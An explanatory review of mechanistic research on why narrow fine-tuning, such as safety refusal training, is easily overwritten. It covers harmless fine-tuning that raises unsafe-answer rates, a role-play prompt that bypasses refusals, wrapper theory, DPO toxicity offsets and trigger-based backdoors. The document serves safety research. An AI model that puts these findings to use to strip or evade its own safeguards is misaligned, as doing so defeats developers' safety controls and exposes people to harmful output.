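# Why narrow fine-tuned behaviours in language models are easily overwritten or removed

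## What narrow fine-tuning is and how its fragility is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests or keep to a format, and researchers use it to plant a single false fact or an odd habit for study. A few hundred examples are often enough. But a little more training, even on unrelated material, can undo behaviour learned from a small, uniform dataset, and sometimes a change of prompt is enough. Several explanations for this fragility disagree about what the fine-tuning changed inside the model.

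In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, that refused every harmful request on a test set. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples that contained no refusals, the same models answered between 59.6% and 85.7% of those requests. The models have seven and eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most models in this literature are also small, because most of the experiments need access to the weights.

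### From pretraining to narrow fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer or decline questions.

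Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. Given prompts uᵢ and desired answers aᵢ, training minimises −Σ log π(aᵢ | uᵢ), where π(a | u) is the probability that the model assigns to answer a after prompt u. Minimising this loss makes the desired answers more likely after their prompts. The loss has no term for any other prompt, so the effect on other prompts depends on how the weight changes generalise.

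Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, works from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on human preferences without reinforcement learning. In the notation of Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, lightly adapted, the loss for one pair is

−log sigmoid(β log P − β log N), with P = π(y₊ | w) / π₀(y₊ | w) and N = π(y₋ | w) / π₀(y₋ | w).

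Here w is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the original. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how much a given gap between P and N affects the loss. When training starts, the two models are identical, so P and N both equal 1 and the loss is log 2. The loss falls as P rises relative to N, whether because the preferred answer becomes more likely or because the rejected one becomes less likely. P and N are both measured relative to the original model, so DPO trains the model to shift from its starting probabilities.

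Training with either objective can update every weight, which is called full fine-tuning, or only a small set of added weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the most common version of the second approach. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. People usually choose LoRA to save memory, but its limit on rank matters more here. The change to each matrix in this example can have rank 16 at most, so results from LoRA may not carry over to full fine-tuning, or the other way round.

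Fine-tuning is narrow when its data are all of one kind, such as refusals or statements of one false fact. The term describes the dataset, and the resulting behaviour can be much broader. Guo and colleagues used only 256 safety examples to reduce the share of harmful test requests a Llama 3.1 model answered from 6.2% to zero, on a benchmark separate from the training data. Narrow training on bad examples can likewise produce broad bad behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the case above, the refusal data were the narrow set. The 100 harmless examples that weakened the refusals came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers.

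### Three kinds of removal

Authors who write that a behaviour "came off" a model may mean any of three events, and each supports a different inference.

Reverse fine-tuning is later training that pushes a fine-tuned model back towards its earlier behaviour. Its simplest form trains the model on examples of what the fine-tuning suppressed, such as compliant answers after training on refusals. If the old behaviour returns, the new examples may have taught it afresh, so it is important to measure how quickly it returns. A return after far fewer examples than the model would need to learn the behaviour from scratch suggests that much of it was still in place.

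In principle, later training on unrelated data avoids this ambiguity. The data contain no examples of the old behaviour, so if it reappears, it must come from what the model already had. But "unrelated" is a matter of degree. For example, a dataset in which every request receives a helpful answer may contain nothing harmful, but it still trains the model to answer rather than refuse.

A prompt that overrides the fine-tuned behaviour does not change the weights. If different wording brings back the behaviour from before fine-tuning, the weights must still support it, and the fine-tuning controlled only when it appears. Whether a prompt succeeds or fails does not show how well the fine-tuned behaviour would survive further training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that, after a very short fine-tuning, a role-play instruction that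 the original models frequently resisted got past most refusals.

The same study first reported that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and measured the share of answers that received a 5. The table gives that share before and after fine-tuning. The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation.

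| Later training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples (opposite data) | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Data that opposed the safety training did far more damage than harmless data, with far fewer examples. The ten-example run on Llama-2 updated the weights only five times, whereas the safety training had used very many more examples. Qi and colleagues inferred from this imbalance that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". They suggested that harmless datasets might weaken safety through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones, or through a tension between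 being helpful and being harmless, but they tested neither explanation. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. Mixing 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate from 31.8% to 22.1%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning.

The Llama-2-7b-Chat refusals in these results came from a long programme of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training, not from a small uniform dataset. So this kind of fragility is not limited to narrowly trained behaviours, and whether narrow data make it worse is a separate question.

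### Counting unsafe answers

Nearly all of this evidence depends on the unsafe-answer rate, which papers usually call the attack success rate. It is the share of harmful test requests that get an answer labelled unsafe by a judge, almost always another language model. The rate therefore depends on the test requests and the judge as well as on the model being tested. Papers also differ in what they count as unsafe. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the top harm score, whereas Guo and colleagues used a binary verdict from a different judge, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

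In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested how much these choices matter. They used LoRA to fine-tune four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, with one to eight billion parameters, on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, two sets of reasoning problems, a set of multiple-choice science questions and a set of true-or-false questions. After each of five passes through the data, they measured the model's accuracy on the task and gave it 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmark subsets. They also measured the perplexity of its answers, meaning how improbable the text is under a reference model (here GPT-2), as a rough gauge of incoherence.

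Fine-tuning on multiple-choice and true-or-false data sometimes caused swings in measured safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues traced these largely to lost coherence, which the safety classifier mistook for lost safety. Models trained on these sets often answered other prompts in the same format. When asked to help destroy the evidence of a killing, one Llama model replied only "FALSE". Such replies are useless to anyone planning harm, but Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, labelled many of them unsafe. For the Qwen-3-8B model with the best multiple-choice accuracy, the measured rate of unsafe responses rose from 6.8% before fine-tuning to 35.8% after it.

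Automated judges can agree closely with human raters on answers from ordinary commercial models. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) for one judge of 0.86 on unsafe compliance and 0.91 on refusal. Judges become less reliable when fine-tuning pushes the answers outside the range of text they were built for.

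Even when a model's answers are coherent, judges may measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, with a classifier that checks whether the model complied with the request. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, since a model can answer a dangerous question safely without refusing it. For the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. The choice of test requests could also reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

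Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. For Qwen-3-4B, which started with an unsafe-answer rate of 27%, most of the harmless datasets left the selected model safer than before. Harmless fine-tuning therefore does not always weaken refusals. These results are not directly comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only LoRA, on thousands of examples, whereas the collapse after 100 examples followed full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues also trained on free-form answers, which are unlikely to make a model reply in single letters. Reporting perplexity beside every unsafe-answer rate, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend, would settle such doubts with little extra work. They also argue for measuring the model's internals, and the explanations of fragility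 depend on that kind of evidence.

### What happens inside the network

The models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector after any layer is the token's initial encoding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A final matrix converts the vector after the last layer into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

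A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, then processes each position separately, and its output is a sum over thousands of neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x).

Here x is the residual stream that enters the layer. Neuron i takes the dot product of x and its key vector kᵢ, and the function σ turns the result into an activation mᵢ, which is typically at or near zero when x and kᵢ match poorly. The neuron then adds its value vector vᵢ, scaled by mᵢ, to the stream. The formula omits constant bias terms. Llama 3 and many other recent models use a gated version, in which mᵢ is the product of two terms, each computed from a dot product with x, but the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

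This interpretation comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, retrieved the training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Some were shallow, such as text that ends in the word "substitutes", and others concerned meaning, such as passages about television programmes. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, so the layer's output usually combines contributions from hundreds of neurons.

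Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out how one contribution changes the prediction. Adding mᵢvᵢ to the stream multiplies the relative probability of a token by exp(e · mᵢvᵢ), where e is that token's vector in the output matrix. The product e · vᵢ is fixed by the weights and ranks the tokens that the neuron promotes, while mᵢ depends on the input and scales this effect. Many value vectors favour recognisable groups of words, such as drinks or pronouns, but annotators could link only 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

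Under this formula, fine-tuning can stop a neuron from promoting insults, for example, in several ways. Training can change the value vector, so that the neuron writes something else, or the key vector, so that different inputs activate it. It can also leave both vectors unchanged and shift the stream x that arrives from earlier layers, so that kᵢ · x stays low and the neuron hardly fires. Behaviour looks much the same in each case, but in the last one the neuron can still promote insults, and anything that moves x back will reactivate it.

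### Four tools and their limits

A probe is a simple classifier, often a single linear function, trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Lee and colleagues trained one to tell toxic from non-toxic comments using the last layer of GPT-2 medium, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method's promises and shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*. A probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a representation can contain leftover information that no later layer uses. A flexible enough probe may even find a pattern in noise, so careful studies also train the probe on random labels. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to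 detect it.

The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the computation stopped there, and shows which tokens score highest. Repeating this at every layer traces how a prediction forms. For instance, a refusal word may rise in the ranking through the middle layers and then be overtaken by other tokens. But the method assumes that middle layers encode information in the same format as the last one, which they may not. Like a probe, it is observational, so it does not prove that the tokens it shows affect later computation.

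In pruning, the experimenter deletes weights or whole neurons and tests the model again. Deleting neuron i removes mᵢvᵢ from the sum. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), for example, applied this method to safety training. Pruning is most informative when a small deletion restores an ability that seemed lost, because the deletion can't have taught the model that ability. The loss of a behaviour is harder to interpret. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that setting activations to zero disrupts every function that relied on them, and that zero has no special meaning in the network. A behaviour can also survive the deletion of a part that normally produces it, because backup components take over. In one study cited in that paper, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

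Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces activations with others from a real run of the model. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but inserts the activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run at one layer and position. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer. In studies of fine-tuning, the two runs can instead use the same prompt in the original and fine-tuned models.

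Copying activations from a model that has a behaviour into one that has lost it tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activations were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If a behaviour needs two components, restoring only one doesn't bring the behaviour back, even though both are necessary. Damaging one component has no effect if the other can produce the behaviour alone, even though both contribute. Any result also holds only for the kind of prompts tested. A patch late in the network includes the effects of all earlier layers, so a late patch that restores a behaviour does not show that the damage began there.

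## Fine-tuning as a small change on top of intact abilities

One explanation for the fragility is that narrow fine-tuning changes very little. On this view, the abilities from pretraining stay in the network and the new behaviour is a small adjustment to their output, so the old behaviour returns once something removes the adjustment. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea in detail and calls the adjustment a wrapper. The experiments mostly used tiny transformers on artificial tasks, because the researchers needed to know what the model could do before fine-tuning, and nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's abilities.

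### Capabilities and wrappers

Jain and colleagues split every input into an identifier, which specifies the task, and the data d to perform it on. A model has a capability f if, for every input with the right identifier, a linear function of the activations at some layer gives the correct result f(d). That layer need not be the last, so a model can have a capability that never shows in its answers. The definition applies only to a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only 8-bit numbers. Jain and colleagues call it an idealisation. It fits their artificial tasks well, but real capabilities will meet it only roughly.

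Suppose that fine-tuning can turn f(d) into g(f(d)), by applying a further function g to the old result, and that this gives the right answer on every example in the fine-tuning dataset. Then f is strongly relevant to the new task if g(f(d)) is also right on all other inputs of the same kind, and only weakly relevant if it is wrong on some of them. For example, if the task is to continue a film review in the same tone, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant. Spotting negation words is weakly relevant, because they often appear in bad reviews but also occur in "not bad".

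When the available capability was only weakly relevant, Jain and colleagues could often trace g to particular neurons or layers in the second half of the network. In those cases they call g a wrapper.

### A shortcut in a counting task

In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained a six-layer transformer with about three million parameters on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Each string came with a question, such as how many times the letter a occurs in the last 40 positions. They then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps to count only the letter b. They could also construct the fine-tuning strings so that each contained exactly one more b than a.

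A string x contains a(x) a's and b(x) b's. The pretrained model already computes f(x) = a(x), and in every rigged string b(x) = a(x) + 1. So the model can score perfectly on these strings by applying g(n) = n + 1 to f(x), without learning to count b's. It would then output seven for any string with six a's, which is correct if the string has seven b's but wrong if it has two.

The fine-tuned models made this mistake. In one run, only 0.1% of the counting questions in pretraining had involved the letter b, and the model counted it correctly 27.1% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on rigged strings at a moderate learning rate, it scored 100% on rigged test strings and 0% on strings without the fixed difference. Its accuracy at counting the letter a on those ordinary strings fell from 100% to 17.5%, so anyone who looked only at its answers would have concluded that it had lost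 the old skill.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on a transformer whose weights they had compiled from their own counting program, using a tool called Tracr. The scores were 98.3% with the fixed difference and 0.2% without it. Because they knew how the compiled program worked, they could also see that the attention layer still attended to the a's and almost ignored the b's.

### Pruning, probing and reverse fine-tuning

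If a wrapper hides the old skill, deleting the wrapper should restore the skill. Jain and colleagues searched for the wrapper by multiplying each neuron's weights (here, one row of a weight matrix) by the gradient of the loss on the old task, which estimates how much removing the neuron would improve performance on that task. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting the 5 to 15 highest-scoring neurons restored the ability to count a, while accuracy on b fell. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a by more than 60%. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so the higher accuracy did not come from always giving one common number.

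The search for these neurons used correct answers to the old questions, but deleting the neurons can't have taught the model to count. This experiment is therefore the best evidence for the wrapper view.

The probes are weaker evidence that fine-tuning leaves abilities intact. Jain and colleagues trained a linear probe on the residual stream after each layer of the fine-tuned models, and it could usually read off the number of a's about as well as in the pretrained model. They tested on strings without the fixed difference between the numbers of a's and b's, so the probe could not work out one from the other. Its accuracy dropped only in models that had rarely seen b in pretraining and were then fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates. But a network that computes a(x) + 1 has to compute a(x) on the way, so we would expect the probe to succeed in a wrapped model. Its success also doesn't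 show that later layers could still use the count.

Reverse fine-tuning tests whether a model can still use an earlier capability. Jain and colleagues took models that had learned to count b and trained them to count a again, usually at a lower learning rate than before. For comparison, they also trained a model that had learned to count b in pretraining and had never counted a. This model needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and did so only at the higher learning rate. Models with a strongly relevant capability recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with a weakly relevant one in about 3,000.

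The first of these gaps is large, but the second, found in the models where wrappers form, is modest. A reduction of a third suggests that part of the old skill survived, but it is also consistent with fine-tuning having partly damaged that skill. For wrappers, then, the speed of recovery is weaker evidence of an intact skill than pruning is.

Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the skill on purpose. They took models that could correctly count the a's in a text and trained them to give the number of b's instead. Reverse fine-tuning restored the correct answers about as quickly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, and probes could still read the number of a's. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) reports a similar result for a language model's circuits. Toxic fine-tuning corrupted the circuits, but the model relearned its original mechanisms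 when it was retrained on the original data.

A returning behaviour does not prove that later training undid the earlier change. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models to suppress refusal. Refusals partly returned after further training, even though that training reversed only about 0.4% of the edit on average.

Changing the prompt could also bypass the wrapper. In one version of the counting task, three symbols all meant "count". During pretraining, the first symbol appeared with every letter and the other two appeared only with a. Fine-tuning on b used only the first symbol. Afterwards, the model could no longer count a when the question used that symbol. With either of the other two, it counted a perfectly, provided that b had been common enough in pretraining.

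Both kinds of removal from the real refusal experiments thus have a counterpart in the toy model. One difference is that reverse fine-tuning used examples of the old task, whereas refusals can weaken after training on harmless instructions. Jain and colleagues infer that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by training the model on a task that uses the wrapped ability. This would fit the refusal results, but the counting experiments did not test it.

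### Deleting plot twists

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained models with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story came with an instruction that listed features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist. After pretraining, the models could write coherent stories to order. Jain and colleagues then tried to delete the ability to write twists in three ways:

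- Filtering removed all stories with twists from the fine-tuning data.
- Filtering with relabelling also replaced the instruction for another feature, foreshadowing, with the instruction for a twist.
- Filtering with false instructions added a request for a twist to stories that had none, which taught the model to ignore the request.

The model then underwent reverse fine-tuning on stories that all had twists. The control was a model pretrained on data without twists, then fine-tuned on the same stories. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classifier, 92% accurate on held-out stories, labelled each generated story as having a twist or not. The table shows the share labelled as having a twist, for the higher of two fine-tuning rates.

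| Model | Before reversal | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering with relabelling | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering with false instructions | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control (no twists in pretraining) | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first column shows that filtering alone left twists in 44% of the stories, and in 69% at the lower rate, so there was little deletion to reverse. Only the false instructions brought the share down to the control's level, so they allow the fair comparison. That comparison still favours the wrapper view, because after 30 steps the share had risen to 56%, against 31% for the control. At the lower rate it had risen to 44%.

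These figures are rough, because the samples were probably small and the classifier makes errors. All but one of the percentages in the full results match a whole number of sixteenths, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. The loss on twist stories is a better measure, because it doesn't depend on a small sample or a classifier. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, and the control's loss never got as low. Probes gave broadly similar results. At the lower learning rate, none of the three methods removed a meaningful amount of information about twists from the activations, and at the higher rate they removed a little more.

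### Why the learning rate and the pretraining data matter

A wrapper does not always form. Jain and colleagues varied how many of the fine-tuning strings had the fixed difference between a and b, and how large a step the optimiser took. The table shows how accurately the model that had rarely seen b in pretraining could count b after 10,000 steps, on strings without the fixed difference. A low score means the model had not learned to count b.

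| Share of rigged strings in fine-tuning | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 23.7% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 8.9% | 85.7% | 99.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |

When every string is rigged, the shortcut brings the loss to zero, so nothing in the data pushes the model to look at b, whatever the learning rate. When a fifth of the strings break the pattern, the shortcut gets those strings wrong, and the remaining loss pushes the model towards real counting. Whether it learns to count then depends on the learning rate. Adding one to an existing count takes a small change to the weights, but building a new counter takes a large one, and at a rate of 10⁻⁶ the model stayed too close to its starting point to build it. It still scored 99.7% on rigged strings, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would not have noticed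 that it had failed to learn to count.

Whether the model already has a better solution to draw on depends on the data and length of its pretraining. When b featured in 10% of the counting questions in pretraining, the model could count it with 99.9% accuracy before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with 80% rigged strings, it still scored 99.4% on the ordinary ones. With the same mixture of questions but 50,000 pretraining steps instead of 200,000, its accuracy before fine-tuning was only 15.8%.

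However, good pretraining did not protect the model from perfectly uniform fine-tuning data. A model that had seen b in 30% of its pretraining counting questions started at 99.9% accuracy. It was then fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on strings where a shortcut always gave the right answer. Its accuracy on ordinary strings was still 90.1% after 1,000 steps but fell to 19.6% after 10,000, as it came to rely on the shortcut even though it could already count b correctly. This is relevant to the suspicion that narrow data cause fragility, because a small uniform dataset is likely to contain some pattern that no example contradicts.

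High learning rates can damage the old ability itself. In the compiled model, fine-tuning at a rate of 0.1 disrupted the counting program, and reverse fine-tuning at a low rate could restore the program only when the original fine-tuning had used a lower rate of 0.01. Jain and colleagues limit their claims to fine-tuning at rates well below the pretraining rate, often 10 to 1,000 times lower. Developers commonly use rates in that range.

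Earlier work on image classifiers suggests a geometric reason why gentle fine-tuning preserves so much. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied paths between the weights of trained networks. Two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ are linearly connected when the loss stays low at every point (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ for t between 0 and 1. The researchers trained one network on photographs with a small box whose position revealed the label, and it learned to rely on the box. They trained another on the same photographs without boxes, so it relied on the picture. The loss stayed low along a curved path between the two networks but not along the straight path, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to align them.

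Lubana and colleagues concluded that networks without a straight low-loss path between them use different mechanisms. Ordinary fine-tuning often produces weights that do have such a path back to the pretrained weights. A network that learned to rely on the box may therefore still rely on it after fine-tuning on clean images. This is likely rather than certain, because two networks connected by a straight low-loss path could still use different mechanisms.

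Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights with almost no drop in performance, up to a boundary beyond which their abilities collapse. Harmless fine-tuning that stays within that boundary should keep earlier abilities intact. Unlike random changes, changes in the worst directions raise the loss steeply, and adversarial fine-tuning moves nearly along those directions.

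### Do wrappers exist outside toy tasks?

An obvious objection is that Jain and colleagues found a shortcut because they built one into the task, which the model could solve by adding 1. Refusing a request has no such formula. They reply that work on artificial tasks is meant to produce concrete hypotheses for later experiments, not to explain large language models, and that the TinyStories results show the same pattern in more natural text. The first point is fair, but it concedes that the results on artificial tasks are limited in scope. The TinyStories results support the claim that old abilities survive, but they are weaker evidence about the form of the change, because Jain and colleagues did not locate a wrapper in those models by pruning. In larger models the change may also be less compact, as with DPO, which can leave a small offset spread over many layers.

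In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it because they thought these full-sized models represented real language tasks better than compiled transformers do. They tested entity tracking, which means keeping track of which object is where. A prompt describes the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q") and ends with "Box F contains the", and the model should continue with "apple".

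Using a form of activation patching, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original model that does this in steps. Some heads collect information about each part of the description. Others use that information to determine the position of the right object and pass the position to a last group, which retrieves the object. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the circuit matched the whole model's accuracy of 66%. Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero.

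Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, without adjusting the selection.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Original 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% |

The original model's circuit accounts for 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and each group of heads still has the same function. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the object-fetching heads from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic into the original Llama-7B, the original performed as well as the fine-tuned model. The two models must therefore still encode this information in compatible ways.

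But the circuits identified from scratch in the two arithmetic models had 175 heads, including almost all of the original 72. Fine-tuning therefore added many heads to the circuit, even if they did the same work as the original ones. Arithmetic training also improved entity tracking as a side effect, whereas the fragile behaviours discussed here suppress or redirect existing abilities. The study supports the claim that old mechanisms survive fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning puts a wrapper over them.

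How much fine-tuning changes a model's circuits also depends on the task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues point out that earlier circuit studies used tasks the pretrained model was already good at. They used mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning produced large gains, and found that training added and removed many connections, mostly in the middle layers, and left the early layers almost untouched. Fine-tuning may therefore reuse existing mechanisms where it can and build new ones otherwise, as the counting models did when the data and learning rate allowed it.

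Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined models that generalise surprisingly far from their fine-tuning data. In many cases, LoRA had essentially learned to add one constant vector to the activations, which pushed the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly, with no other change, had the same effect, even for backdoors, which are behaviours that are supposed to appear only after a trigger. LoRA freezes the original weights by design, so the finding here is how simple the added part can be.

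Small additions can also produce large effects in bigger models. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a LoRA of rank 1, the lowest possible, gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning, with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters. This suggests that the model already had most of the reasoning ability before fine-tuning.

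Repair methods test whether abilities survive fine-tuning by trying to recover those it seems to have destroyed. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) separates the weight change from fine-tuning into components by size, keeps the few large ones, and discards the rest as noise, with no further training. Across 14 fine-tuned versions of two models with three and four billion parameters, this recovered about 81% of the lost benchmark performance on average and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task. The result shows that the new skill and most of the damage lay in separable parts of the weight change. It can't show that the lost abilities were still in the fine-tuned model, because discarding part of the change partly restores the original weights.

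*HyperRepair* (2026) describes a method without that weakness. It freezes the fine-tuned weights and adds a small network that corrects the activations. This network's weights are predicted from the model's own activation patterns. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score in their special domains. The 93.4% is a share of the whole score, not of the loss, so it can't be compared with the 81%. But a small network could hardly supply general ability across 15 benchmarks by itself, so most of that ability must still have been in the fine-tuned weights.

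## Fine-tuning as avoiding neurons that stay unchanged

Preference training on a real language model produced a much less compact change than a wrapper. Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, then looked for the neurons that had produced its toxic text. Those neurons were almost unchanged, but the vector reaching them from earlier layers had shifted, so they seldom activated.

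### Finding the toxic neurons

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 feed-forward neurons each, about 98,000 in total, and its residual stream is a vector of 1,024 numbers. Lee and colleagues began by training the toxicity probe on most of a set of 561,808 labelled comments. The probe is linear, and its weights form a vector of 1,024 numbers that defines a direction in the residual stream. The further a comment's vector extends in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the comment being toxic.

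They then used cosine similarity to compare this direction with every neuron's value vector, and kept the 128 most similar. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a value vector by the output matrix shows which words it promotes. One neuron in layer 19 mostly promotes swear words, and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

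Lee and colleagues also tested whether these vectors cause toxic output, since their resemblance to the probe direction doesn't prove that they do. They gave the model 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. The original model scored 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of the layer-19 neuron's value vector from the last layer's residual stream lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245. Both interventions made the model slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, as measured by perplexity.

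### A large effect from a very small change

Lee and colleagues built the training pairs by prompting GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia and generating two continuations of each. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's most likely one. For the rejected one, they used the toxicity probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text. They made 24,576 pairs, although training converged after about 6,700. This is narrow fine-tuning because every pair teaches the same contrast.

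In GPT-2, DPO cut the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Yet every parameter vector, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training. Yang, Sondej and colleagues later measured a similarity of 0.99 for the value vectors of four models with up to eight billion parameters (*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, 2024), so such small changes aren't specific to GPT-2.

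The toxic neurons had much lower average activations on the toxic prompts after fine-tuning. Their key vectors had hardly changed, so the residual stream x that reaches them must have changed. Lee and colleagues subtracted the original model's x from the fine-tuned model's x at the same layer and prompt, and called the difference an offset. In layer 19, the offset pointed in roughly the same direction across prompts and moved x out of the region where the toxic neurons activate.

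The offset that reaches layer 19 can build up over the 19 earlier layers, which contain about 78,000 neurons. If each neuron adds a tiny amount in the same direction, the total can be large even though no single neuron has changed noticeably. The changes must share a direction because random changes mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of neurons. For 78,000 neurons, aligned changes add up to about 280 times as much as random changes of the same size.

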